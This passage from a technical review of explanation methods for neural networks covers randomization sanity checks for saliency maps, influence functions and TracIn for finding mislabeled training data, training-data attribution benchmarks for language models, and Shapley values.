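Two further experiments in the same paper did not change the weights. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more with the gradient than with Guided Backpropagation. Nie's group also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. A developer using Guided Backpropagation to find the cause of that mistake would have seen almost the same map for the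 right answer as for the wrong one.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, gave a related account based on products of non-negative matrices. Think of a method that sends a signal down through the network, multiplying it by a matrix at each layer. The upper layers determine the signal that arrives, and the lower layers do the remaining multiplications. If the matrices contain no negative numbers, different starting signals can quickly become alike. Take the matrix

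$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it to two signals that have nothing in common, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$:

| Times multiplied by $A$ | First signal | Second signal | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 37° |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 13° |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 4° |

Each multiplication triples the sum of a signal's two entries but leaves the difference between them at 1. After three layers the sum is 27, so the difference is a small part of the total and would be hard to see in a map scaled for display. Randomizing the upper layers would change the starting signal but have little effect on the final map. Changing the lower layers would change the matrix, which could change the map a lot.

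This argument applies most directly to some versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP passes a class score down through the network by dividing each unit's share among the inputs that contributed to it, and its $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions. Guided Backpropagation removes negative signals but keeps negative weights, which can keep different signals from becoming alike. For example, if the two 1s in $A$ were −1s and each step set negative results to zero, $(1, 0)$ would become $(8, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would become $(0, 8)$, still at right angles. So positive signals alone are not enough to make Guided Backpropagation's maps alike, and the averaging over many filters that Nie's group describe also matters.

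### The choice of pictures

Yona and Greenfeld express their objection, that a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to the digit in an MNIST picture, as a causal graph with four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the model $M$ (trained or random) and the map $S$. The model and the image both affect the map. The task affects the model, because training depends on it, and also affects the image, because the test pictures come from the same task. The model and the map are therefore connected by a second path, which runs from the model back to the task and then through the image to the map. Yona and Greenfeld treat this path as confounding and propose to remove it by averaging over tasks:

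$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random model, and $\Lambda(x)$ is the effect of training on the map for image $x$. The original test is the case with a single natural task.

"Confounding" may not be the best word for the problem, because an experimenter who compares two models on the same picture has already held the image constant. The objection still matters because "trained" can refer to many different models, depending on what the developer trained them to do. A test with one task measures the effect of one kind of training, while an average over several tasks covers more kinds. A method that gives similar maps on one task may give different maps on another.

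Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which the right maps would differ. In the first, they deleted half of the digit from each MNIST picture with probability one half, and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. Whole digits can occur in both this task and the usual one, so both terms in the sum apply to them. For these digits, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the random network and the network trained to detect missing halves.

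In another experiment they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The experiment closest to ordinary photographs used pairs of small ImageNet pictures. One picture in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso and bananas, and the other came from a group that included baboons and payphones. Each pair's label was the class of its picture from the first group. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet18 network reached an accuracy of about 77 per cent. For an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network's map covered both pictures.

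These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is completely independent of the model. They are weaker evidence of how much it depends on the upper layers. In the paired task, pictures from the second group never affected the right answer, so the network could have learned filters that respond weakly to baboons and payphones whatever the class. Guided Backpropagation would then leave out the baboon even if it were insensitive to everything above the filters. A harder test would use the same trained network to generate explanations for two classes that are both in the picture. The paper also supports its conclusions with example maps rather than a measure of similarity over many pictures.

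Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) also varied the model and the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites their finding that the same attribution method can perform very differently across combinations of model and task.

### Noise and surviving activity

Binder's group have a different complaint, which is that a method can score well by being noisy. For each window, SSIM multiplies a term that compares average brightness by this one:

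$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in the window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, so the expression is too. A method that ignored the model and drew new random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score.

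An experimenter could detect that method by running it twice on the same trained network, since the two maps would differ as much as maps made before and after randomization. The speckle in a gradient map is harder to deal with because it stays the same from run to run. In deep ReLU networks, it resembles noise and changes when the parameters change, so a low SSIM after randomization could mean that a gradient map reflects what the network has learned, or just that the map is speckled.

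A second problem with randomizing the top layers first is that parts of an accurate map can stay the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, random or not, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized the upper layers of VGG-16, the lake and other uniform surfaces stayed unimportant in the LRP maps, and outlines such as a fish's kept their scores.

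Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to remain influential. Suppose one group of inputs to a unit is at least $K$ times as active as another group of the same size, and the unit's weights are random with mean zero. By a theorem in the same paper, the probability that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan K}{\pi}$$

For $K = 10$ this is about 3 per cent. The result covers only a single unit, but the maps from whole networks looked consistent with it.

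Many modern architectures also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder's group randomized one late layer in ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map barely changed. The small change in the map was accurate, because the model was still doing much of what it had done before.

The paper then compares the randomization test with an occlusion test. Binder's group took the 30 regions of each photograph with the highest average scores, blurred them one after another, and measured how far the model's confidence fell. If a map correctly identifies what the model uses, the confidence should fall quickly. They ran the occlusion test on three ImageNet networks and averaged the results over 1,000 photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input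 and Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation did worse than these three in the randomization test.

This is a serious objection to using the randomization test to rank methods, but it doesn't explain Guided Backpropagation's result. Adebayo's team continued until every layer was random, and the maps still didn't change. No trained lower layers were left whose activity could explain this, but the image recovery that Nie's group describe can. The occlusion result also has a weakness, because blurring removes edges, which most image classifiers need. A map that marks the strongest edges might therefore do well with many different networks. Binder's group acknowledge that blurred patches make the pictures somewhat unrealistic, but point out that the occlusion test at least examines the trained model that people will use.

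They advise treating randomization as a binary test of whether the explanation changed, and not favoring one passing method over another because its maps changed more.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems with two new versions. In the first, Smooth MPRT, the experimenter adds noise to the input 50 times, averages the resulting maps for each model and compares the averages. The experimenter also randomizes from the bottom layer up, which destroys the learned filters first. In the second, Efficient MPRT, the experimenter compares only the trained network and the fully random one, and doesn't measure the similarity of their maps at all. The score is the relative rise in the complexity of the map:

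$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random one, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into the $i$-th of $B$ bins. A map with a few bright areas on an even background has low entropy $\xi$, because most of its pixels fall into a few bins. The reasoning is that a random network has learned nothing worth highlighting, so randomization should make a good method's map more disordered. A method that produces pure noise does not score well, because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomization.

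The results reduce the apparent advantage of gradient methods. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging out the noise made the maps from before and after randomization more similar to each other for the gradient and SmoothGrad, and had little effect for Guided Backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so most of the difference between methods remained. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

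Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. They disturbed the inputs and the models slightly or severely, and measured whether each test's scores and rankings stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. One of the two new versions scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, though often by small margins that were not statistically significant. The best score was 0.74, for Efficient MPRT on MNIST, where the original scored 0.60. On VGG-16, with the same set of methods, Efficient MPRT scored 0.651 and the original 0.650.

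Efficient MPRT can miss changes that matter for debugging, because the entropy depends on how many pixels have each score and not on where those pixels are. If a map's highlight moved from the animal's face to the snow without changing in size or brightness, the score would be zero. Random scores didn't always come last under this version either, and in some settings LRP, GradCAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

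The maps from every method in the study changed to some degree under randomization, so Hedström's group conclude that all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the two-outcome test that Binder's group recommend. If any change counts as a pass, the test excludes very little beyond edge detectors. Requiring a large change means choosing a threshold, and noise in the maps affects that choice.

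### What a pass and a failure show

Researchers who propose new explanation methods often report that their methods pass the randomization test, but the standard of evidence varies. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces a visual explanation method for convolutional networks, shows its method passing on one example image, using cascading randomization of VGG-16. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports that when only the last layer was randomized, the rank correlation between old and new explanations was 0.18 for its Greedy-AS method, compared with 0.30 for the gradient and for Integrated Gradients. The paper treats this as a pass. SHAP scored even lower, at 0.11, but given the problem with noise, none of these gaps is a good reason to prefer one method to another.

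*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) extends the randomization test to methods that also estimate the uncertainty of their explanations. It proposes checking that this uncertainty rises as the experimenter randomizes more layers.

Passing this test shows only that the explanation changed when the parameters did, for the images and layers used. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) therefore treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. It also recommends drawing the random parameters several times, because a single draw could happen to produce a similar map.

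A method that fails the test may be insensitive to the parameters, but its maps may also look alike before and after randomization because they share black pixels, their signs were discarded, activity in the lower layers survived, or the picture has only one object to highlight. An experimenter can rule out most of these other causes by keeping the signs, randomizing every layer, and using pictures with several objects, only one of which matters to the task. If the maps still look alike, there is good reason not to use the method for debugging.

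Guided Backpropagation has failed tests on ordinary photographs and X-rays with every layer random, but has passed on pictures built so that the right maps would differ. These results are compatible if its maps depend mostly on the filters in the lower layers. Its usefulness for debugging would then depend on which layers contain the fault. A developer who adapts an existing image network might keep its convolutional layers and retrain only the fully connected layers above them. If the network behaved like the VGG-16 in Nie's experiments, a version that relied on snow and a version that relied on faces would get nearly the same Guided Backpropagation map. The gradient would be more likely to differ, although its speckle might make the difference hard to see.

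## Testing dependence on the training data

Comparing a trained network with one with random parameters can't show whether an explanation reflects which inputs went with which labels, because the random network has learned nothing from data. To test this, an experimenter can scramble the labels and train the network as usual. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this label randomization test in 2018, alongside the parameter test. Its results are harder to interpret than the parameter test's, because a network trained on different labels also ends up with different parameters.

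### How the label randomization test works

The experimenter copies the training set and shuffles the labels in the copy. The pictures and the number of examples in each class stay the same, but a picture of a 3 may now be labeled 8. The experimenter trains one network on the original set and another with the same architecture on the copy, then compares their maps for the same test pictures.

The second network can only memorize its training labels, because shuffling them leaves no rule to learn. Adebayo's team trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of its training pictures. On test pictures, these networks did no better than guessing and couldn't, for example, tell a 3 from an 8.

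The team used MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with the same kinds of small network as in the parameter test. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. GradCAM maps also changed, becoming more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive scores in the map from the shuffled-label network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in the signs of their scores, and the shape of the digit remained clear. This effect was strongest on MNIST, where the black background always scores zero, but the clothing pictures in Fashion MNIST showed a similar effect.

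Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation. In their example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map might still show the outline of an organ, which a doctor could take as a medical reason for the diagnosis.

The outline that remains in the map is weaker evidence against a method than it seems, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld gave about the parameter test. A network that memorizes random labels for MNIST must also rely on the pen strokes, so a map that highlights them may be correct.

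Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on a network that finds and names debris in sonar images. They trained a second version on random class labels, with noise added to the positions of the objects. Judging by eye, they concluded that none of their methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation. For some objects, however, the maps from the two networks differed only in texture and in the strength of the scores. In three examples for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the largest scores in the two maps differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. But a huge difference in scale can arise because one network is more certain of its answer, even if both maps highlight the same pixels, since the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

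### What a changed map shows

Training labels affect a gradient map only through the learned parameters. If the map changes when the model is trained on shuffled labels, this shows only that the method responded to a difference between two sets of parameters. Even a method that drew random dots, seeded by the sum of the parameters, would pass this test.

A method can also respond strongly to the labels and still mislead someone who wants to learn which features are associated with them. In the suppressor example from Haufe and colleagues, the best linear model is $X_1 + X_2$, and its gradient is $(1, 1)$. After the labels are shuffled, neither feature predicts them, so the best linear model is a constant with gradient $(0, 0)$. The gradient passes the test, but the original explanation gave $X_2$ the same score as $X_1$ even though $X_2$ is independent of the label.

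Memorization further complicates the test, because a network that has to memorize thousands of arbitrary labels probably needs a more irregular function than one that learns what a 3 looks like, and that alone might change its gradient maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2020) randomized only some of the labels. This is closer to practice, where usually only some of a dataset's labels are wrong, and it lets an experimenter check whether the explanations change more as the share of wrong labels grows.

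Two networks trained on the same true labels will usually give somewhat different maps if they start from different random parameters. The similarity between those maps is the right baseline for the test, because shuffling the labels must reduce similarity below that level to show that the labels affect the maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared true-label networks with shuffled-label networks but did not report this baseline.

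A linear model shows how much the baseline can matter. Suppose the model has more features than training examples, and gradient descent fits it by squared error. Its final weights, which are also its gradient map, are the sum of two perpendicular parts:

$$w = w_{\text{learned}} + w_{\text{start}}$$

The data alone determine $w_{\text{learned}}$, which is the shortest set of weights that fits every label. The other part, $w_{\text{start}}$, is what remains of the random starting weights in directions that no training example affects. Let $a$ and $b$ be the squared lengths of the two parts. Two runs on the true labels with different seeds share only the learned part, so the cosine similarity between their maps is about

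$$\frac{a}{a + b}$$

If $b$ is three times $a$, this is 0.25. Suppose a third run uses shuffled labels and a new seed, and its learned part has the same length as the original but is unrelated to it. Its map will have a similarity of about 0 to the others. Shuffling the labels has therefore lowered the similarity to about 0 from 0.25, not from 1.

If the true-label and shuffled-label runs start from the same seed instead, they share $w_{\text{start}}$, and the similarity is about $b/(a+b)$, or 0.75. The same method on the same data would then appear to fail. An experimenter should train several networks on each set of labels and compare similarity within the true-label group with similarity between the groups.

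### Influence functions

Even a well-controlled label randomization test gives little evidence of whether an explanation can help find individual wrong labels, because a single wrong label barely changes the learned parameters. Rankings of training examples are better suited to this task.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one example had been missing from the training set. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be far too slow, so they used influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, to estimate the change from a single trained model.

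Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the model's loss, or error, on example $z$ when its parameters are $\theta$. Training finds the parameters $\hat{\theta}$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. If one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta})$ gives the direction in parameter space that increases the loss on $z$ fastest. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how strongly the training set constrains the parameters. If few other examples constrain the parameters in some direction, a single example can move them far in that direction.

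Multiplying by the gradient for a test example gives the influence of $z$ on the test loss:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

Removing $z$ is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-I(z, z_{\text{test}})/n$.

Suppose five identical inputs have the labels 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The model must predict the same value $\theta$ for all of them. With a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, the best value is the average label, 1. The gradient for each example is $\theta - y$, and $H$ is 1.

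| Example removed | Gradient | Predicted change in fitted value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 0s | 1 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| The 5 | −4 | −0.8 | −1 |

The odd label has four times as much effect as any other. The influence function gets this ratio right, but each of its estimates is a fifth too small because it treats removing one example out of five as a tiny change. With a thousand examples, the error would be 0.1%.

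Influence functions can be much less accurate for groups of examples than for single ones. Removing all four 0s would raise the fitted value from 1 to 5, a change of 4, but the four separate effects add up to only 1. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) make this objection to any method based on leaving out one example in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. If the training set contains several near-copies of a picture, removing one may have no effect, even though the copies are influential together.

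The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters by removing examples and retraining. For a logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. They retrained this network from its existing parameters rather than from scratch, so differences between random seeds did not affect the comparison.

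Koh and Liang also introduced a defect into medical data. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the original data, 3 had returned. They removed 20 who had not, leaving 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned contributed to the error, while the fourth counteracted it.

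This example shows well what a training-example ranking can add, because the ranking led directly to the faulty part of the data. But the case was favourable, because the model was linear and the influence was divided among only the four remaining children.

### Gradient tracing

Pruthi's group proposed TracIn, which tracks changes in loss during training instead of estimating the effect of removing an example. In its ideal form, a training example's influence on a test example is the total drop in the test example's loss over all the steps that used that training example. If each step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the drop in the test example's loss over the whole of training.

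Computing this would require replaying the whole of training. The practical version uses saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the size of the training steps around that checkpoint. The product is positive when a step that reduces the loss on $z$ also reduces the loss on the test example. TracIn doesn't use a Hessian or require training to have reached a minimum.

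TracIn also relies on approximations. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that the ideal version assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which would be far too slow. Real training steps use batches of examples, so TracIn has to divide each step's effect among them. Pruthi's group checked part of this on MNIST and found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in test loss over single training steps.

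### Finding mislabeled examples

A developer can look for wrong labels by computing each training example's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. A model can usually predict a correctly labeled example from similar examples, so removing it from the training set barely changes the model's loss on it. A mislabeled example often has no similar examples with the same label, so the model fits it only because it was in the training set.

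In the example with five labels, removing the 5 raises its own loss from 8 to 12.5, an increase of 4.5. Removing one of the 0s raises its loss from 0.5 to about 0.78, an increase of 0.28. The 5's self-influence is therefore 16 times as high as a 0's. But its loss before removal is also 16 times as high, so a developer could have found it just by looking for the example with the highest loss. A useful test of self-influence has to compare it with that simpler method.

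Koh and Liang flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They then simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting any wrong labels. Across 40 repetitions, each with different labels flipped, checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking in random order.

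Ordinary loss is likely to be less useful for finding wrong labels when a large network memorizes them. Pruthi's group changed 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to the wrong class to which an earlier model gave the highest probability. A network trained on this data still reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training set, so by the end it fitted nearly all the wrong labels. TracIn also uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when the network may not yet have fitted them. More than 80 per cent of the wrong labels appeared in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so checking the top 10,000 would have found over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 by checking at random.

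Influence functions found less than half of the errors at the same point. The comparison used only the network's last layer for both methods, because the full Hessian required too much computation. It therefore tested a reduced version of influence functions, which is also the version that many developers could run.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, ranked training examples by how much they harmed other predictions instead of by self-influence. They relabeled a fifth of the 9s as 4s, trained a small network to distinguish the two digits, and averaged each training example's influence over all the test images the network got wrong. At one threshold, this flagged almost 90 per cent of the wrong labels and only 0.40 per cent of the correct ones, or about 1,070 real errors and 42 false alarms.

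These errors all went in the same direction, so they were likely to cause the same kind of mistake on the test images. The method also needs correct test labels, and a developer with real data wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use. When the same researchers flipped a fifth of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs in a set of chest X-rays, the mislabeled images again tended to score higher, but they were harder to separate from the correctly labeled ones.

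Most studies from 2025 report small differences between methods on this task:

- *Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped 10 per cent of the labels in samples of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that a mislabeled example scores higher than a correctly labeled one. Every method had a similar AUC.
- *f-INE* (2025) mislabeled a fifth of MNIST. Its new method was only 0.05 per cent better than TracIn on average, and 3.83 per cent better than influence functions. The gap was larger, 13.85 per cent, for TRAK, a method that works with compressed gradients.
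- *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) flipped a fifth of the labels in five text datasets. It found that keeping a random part of each gradient worked about as well as more expensive ways of compressing it.

*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) is an exception, and reports that its own method consistently outperforms TracIn and several kinds of influence function. The method measures each training example's influence on a separate set of examples with clean labels, which a developer may not have.

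Researchers who plant the errors can also tune their methods in ways that a developer could not. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples. The top 10 worked best for one network and the top 100 for another, but choosing between them on that basis requires knowing which labels are wrong.

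A high self-influence score shows that an example is unusual, but its label may still be correct. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes high self-influence as typical of both outliers and wrong labels. A correctly labeled photograph of a rare breed might score as high as a cat labeled "dog", and deleting the photograph would make the model worse on that breed. Self-influence rankings are therefore best used to decide which labels a person should check first.

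### Testing the rankings

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the parameter randomization test to training-example rankings. It scored every training example's relevance to a test input, first with a trained model and then with a random one, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near zero counted as a pass.

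Two further tests check whether the explanations would make sense to a user. The same-class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the model predicted. In the subclass test, the experimenters randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train a model on these. The top-ranked example must come from the same original class as the test input. For instance, if a model classifies a picture of a cat as an animal, the top-ranked example should be a cat and not a frog.

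The team compared 14 measures of relevance on image, text and tabular data. The table shows five of them, with the average share of test inputs that passed:

| Measure of relevance | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
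| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Like the edge detector, similarity of the raw inputs ignores the model, so it ranks examples identically for the trained and random networks. Influence functions depend on the model, but the example they ranked highest usually came from the wrong class.

Hanawa and colleagues traced this to the size of the gradients. The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The influence function is also a dot product, adjusted by the Hessian. A training example with an extremely large gradient can therefore rank first for many different test inputs, even if its gradient is nearly perpendicular to theirs. On CIFAR-10, a few such examples kept appearing at the top regardless of the test image. Cosine similarity avoids this problem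 because it ignores the gradients' lengths.

The near-perfect score for gradient cosine is less impressive than it looks, because the labels are part of the calculation. For a linear classifier, Hanawa's group show that

$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r') \cos(x, x')$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients for two examples, $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are the differences between the model's probabilities and the labels. With only two classes, $\cos(r, r')$ is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. Pixel values are never negative, so $\cos(x, x')$ isn't negative either. Examples from the predicted class will then always rank above the rest, whether or not the prediction is correct. The subclass test is more informative, because the model's labels don't reveal the original classes.

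The task also determines whether an explanation should pass the same-class test. Hanawa's group designed the test for explanations that justify a prediction by showing similar cases, but a training example can influence a prediction without being similar to the case predicted. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, one of the training images that most helped it recognize a particular fish was a picture of a dog.

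The large gradients that spoil the same-class test are useful for finding wrong labels. A badly fitted label tends to produce a long gradient, and an example's self-influence grows with the square of its gradient's length, so the method that did poorly on both class tests can rank examples by self-influence. Gradient cosine, the best method in Hanawa's tests, would give every training example the same score, because the cosine similarity of any gradient with itself is 1.

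### Instability in deep networks

Randomization and same-class tests don't check whether a ranking of training examples identifies the ones that affected the model. The direct check is to remove an example, retrain and see what changes, but in a deep network the effect can be too small to measure reliably. Changing the random seed may alter the predictions more than removing one image out of 50,000.

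Pruthi's group had this problem even on MNIST, with a network of 240,000 parameters. The influence scores were noisy, and training sometimes failed to converge. The group had to use smaller steps and larger batches, which took much longer.

Approximating the Hessian introduces further errors. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Basu and colleagues as evidence that Koh and Liang's approximation may be inaccurate for larger networks. They used only the diagonal of the Hessian for their MNIST network, and only the last layer of their X-ray network. Such approximations can still be good enough to find mislabeled examples, because a wrong label often has a large enough effect to be detected despite the errors. They are less reliable for identifying which of several ordinary examples led to a particular prediction.

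*f-INE* defines influence as an effect that a statistical test can detect despite the variation between training runs. Like the seed baseline for label randomization, this definition requires the effect of the data to be larger than the effect of retraining on the same data with a different seed. On the mislabeled MNIST data, *f-INE*'s scores varied less than those of the other methods.

### Large language models

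Researchers now apply training-example rankings to language models, where retraining to check a ranking takes especially large amounts of computation. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that instead measures how useful the rankings are for practical tasks, and compares them with the results of simpler methods that don't estimate influence.

One task resembles the search for mislabeled examples. The team hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples, such as harmful answers, among 10,000 ordinary conversations and trained models on the mixture. Each method then ranked the training data by its relevance to other unsafe examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included dangerous requests that the assistant had refused. The scores below are average precision for the model Llama 3.1 8B. Average precision is 1 if all the unsafe examples come first and about 0.01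 or less if the order is random.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, a refined gradient method | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Cosine similarity did better than the dot product, as it had in Hanawa's class tests. But comparing the model's internal activity on two texts did better than any of the gradient methods and took less compute. When the team added refusals, WildGuard was almost unaffected, but every method that compares examples got much worse, because a refused request resembles an unsafe conversation in style and subject.

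WildGuard classifies each conversation as harmful or harmless without using the trained model, so its scores would be the same whatever the model had learned, and they don't explain that model. This doesn't matter for cleaning a dataset, where the classifier is the better tool. But if a developer wants to know which examples caused a model's unsafe behaviour, a harmful conversation that had no effect on the model would be a false alarm. Jiao and colleagues partly checked whether examples affected the model by removing the 30 that LESS ranked highest and retraining, and the resulting model was safer.

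The benchmark's other main tracing test is to find which training examples taught a model a particular fact. In earlier tests of this kind, BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines, often did better than influence methods because the right training example used the same words as the question. Jiao's team therefore replaced names in the training examples with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model learned a false fact and word matching was less useful.

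Gradient methods then did clearly better on Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters. The gradient method LESS placed 50 per cent of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 38 per cent for similarity of internal activity and 31 per cent for BM25. On Llama 3.1 8B the advantage almost disappeared. The best gradient method found 62.6 per cent and similarity of internal activity 62.5, while the dot product of gradients, at 22.6, fell below BM25's 31.3. The extra computation for gradients was therefore worthwhile only on the smaller model.

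## Explaining the model and explaining the data

In the *DATE-LM* experiments, the safety classifier WildGuard was good at finding harmful training conversations, but its scores gave no information about the trained model. Feature attribution has a less obvious version of this problem, because the same method can explain either a model or the model's training data, depending on how the user sets it up. The two setups can give different results for the same model and input, even when both are correct. Most of the debate about this concerns Shapley values.

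### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time in a random order. Each member's Shapley value is the average amount by which the earnings rise when that member joins. If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ would earn by itself, and the whole team $N$ has $n$ members, then member $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

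In feature attribution, the members are the features and the earnings are the model's output. Two features can join in only two orders, so the first one's score is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

The difficulty lies in defining $v(S)$, because most models can't run on part of an input. A loan model that expects an income and an age needs some value for age, even if the user only wants to know what income contributes. The usual solution is to fill in the unknown features many times with values from the data and average the outputs. Interventional attribution draws these values without regard to the known features, and observational attribution draws them from cases that match the known features:

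$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ are the unknown features. If the applicant's income is £20,000, the interventional version draws ages from the whole population, while the observational version draws them from people who earn £20,000. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

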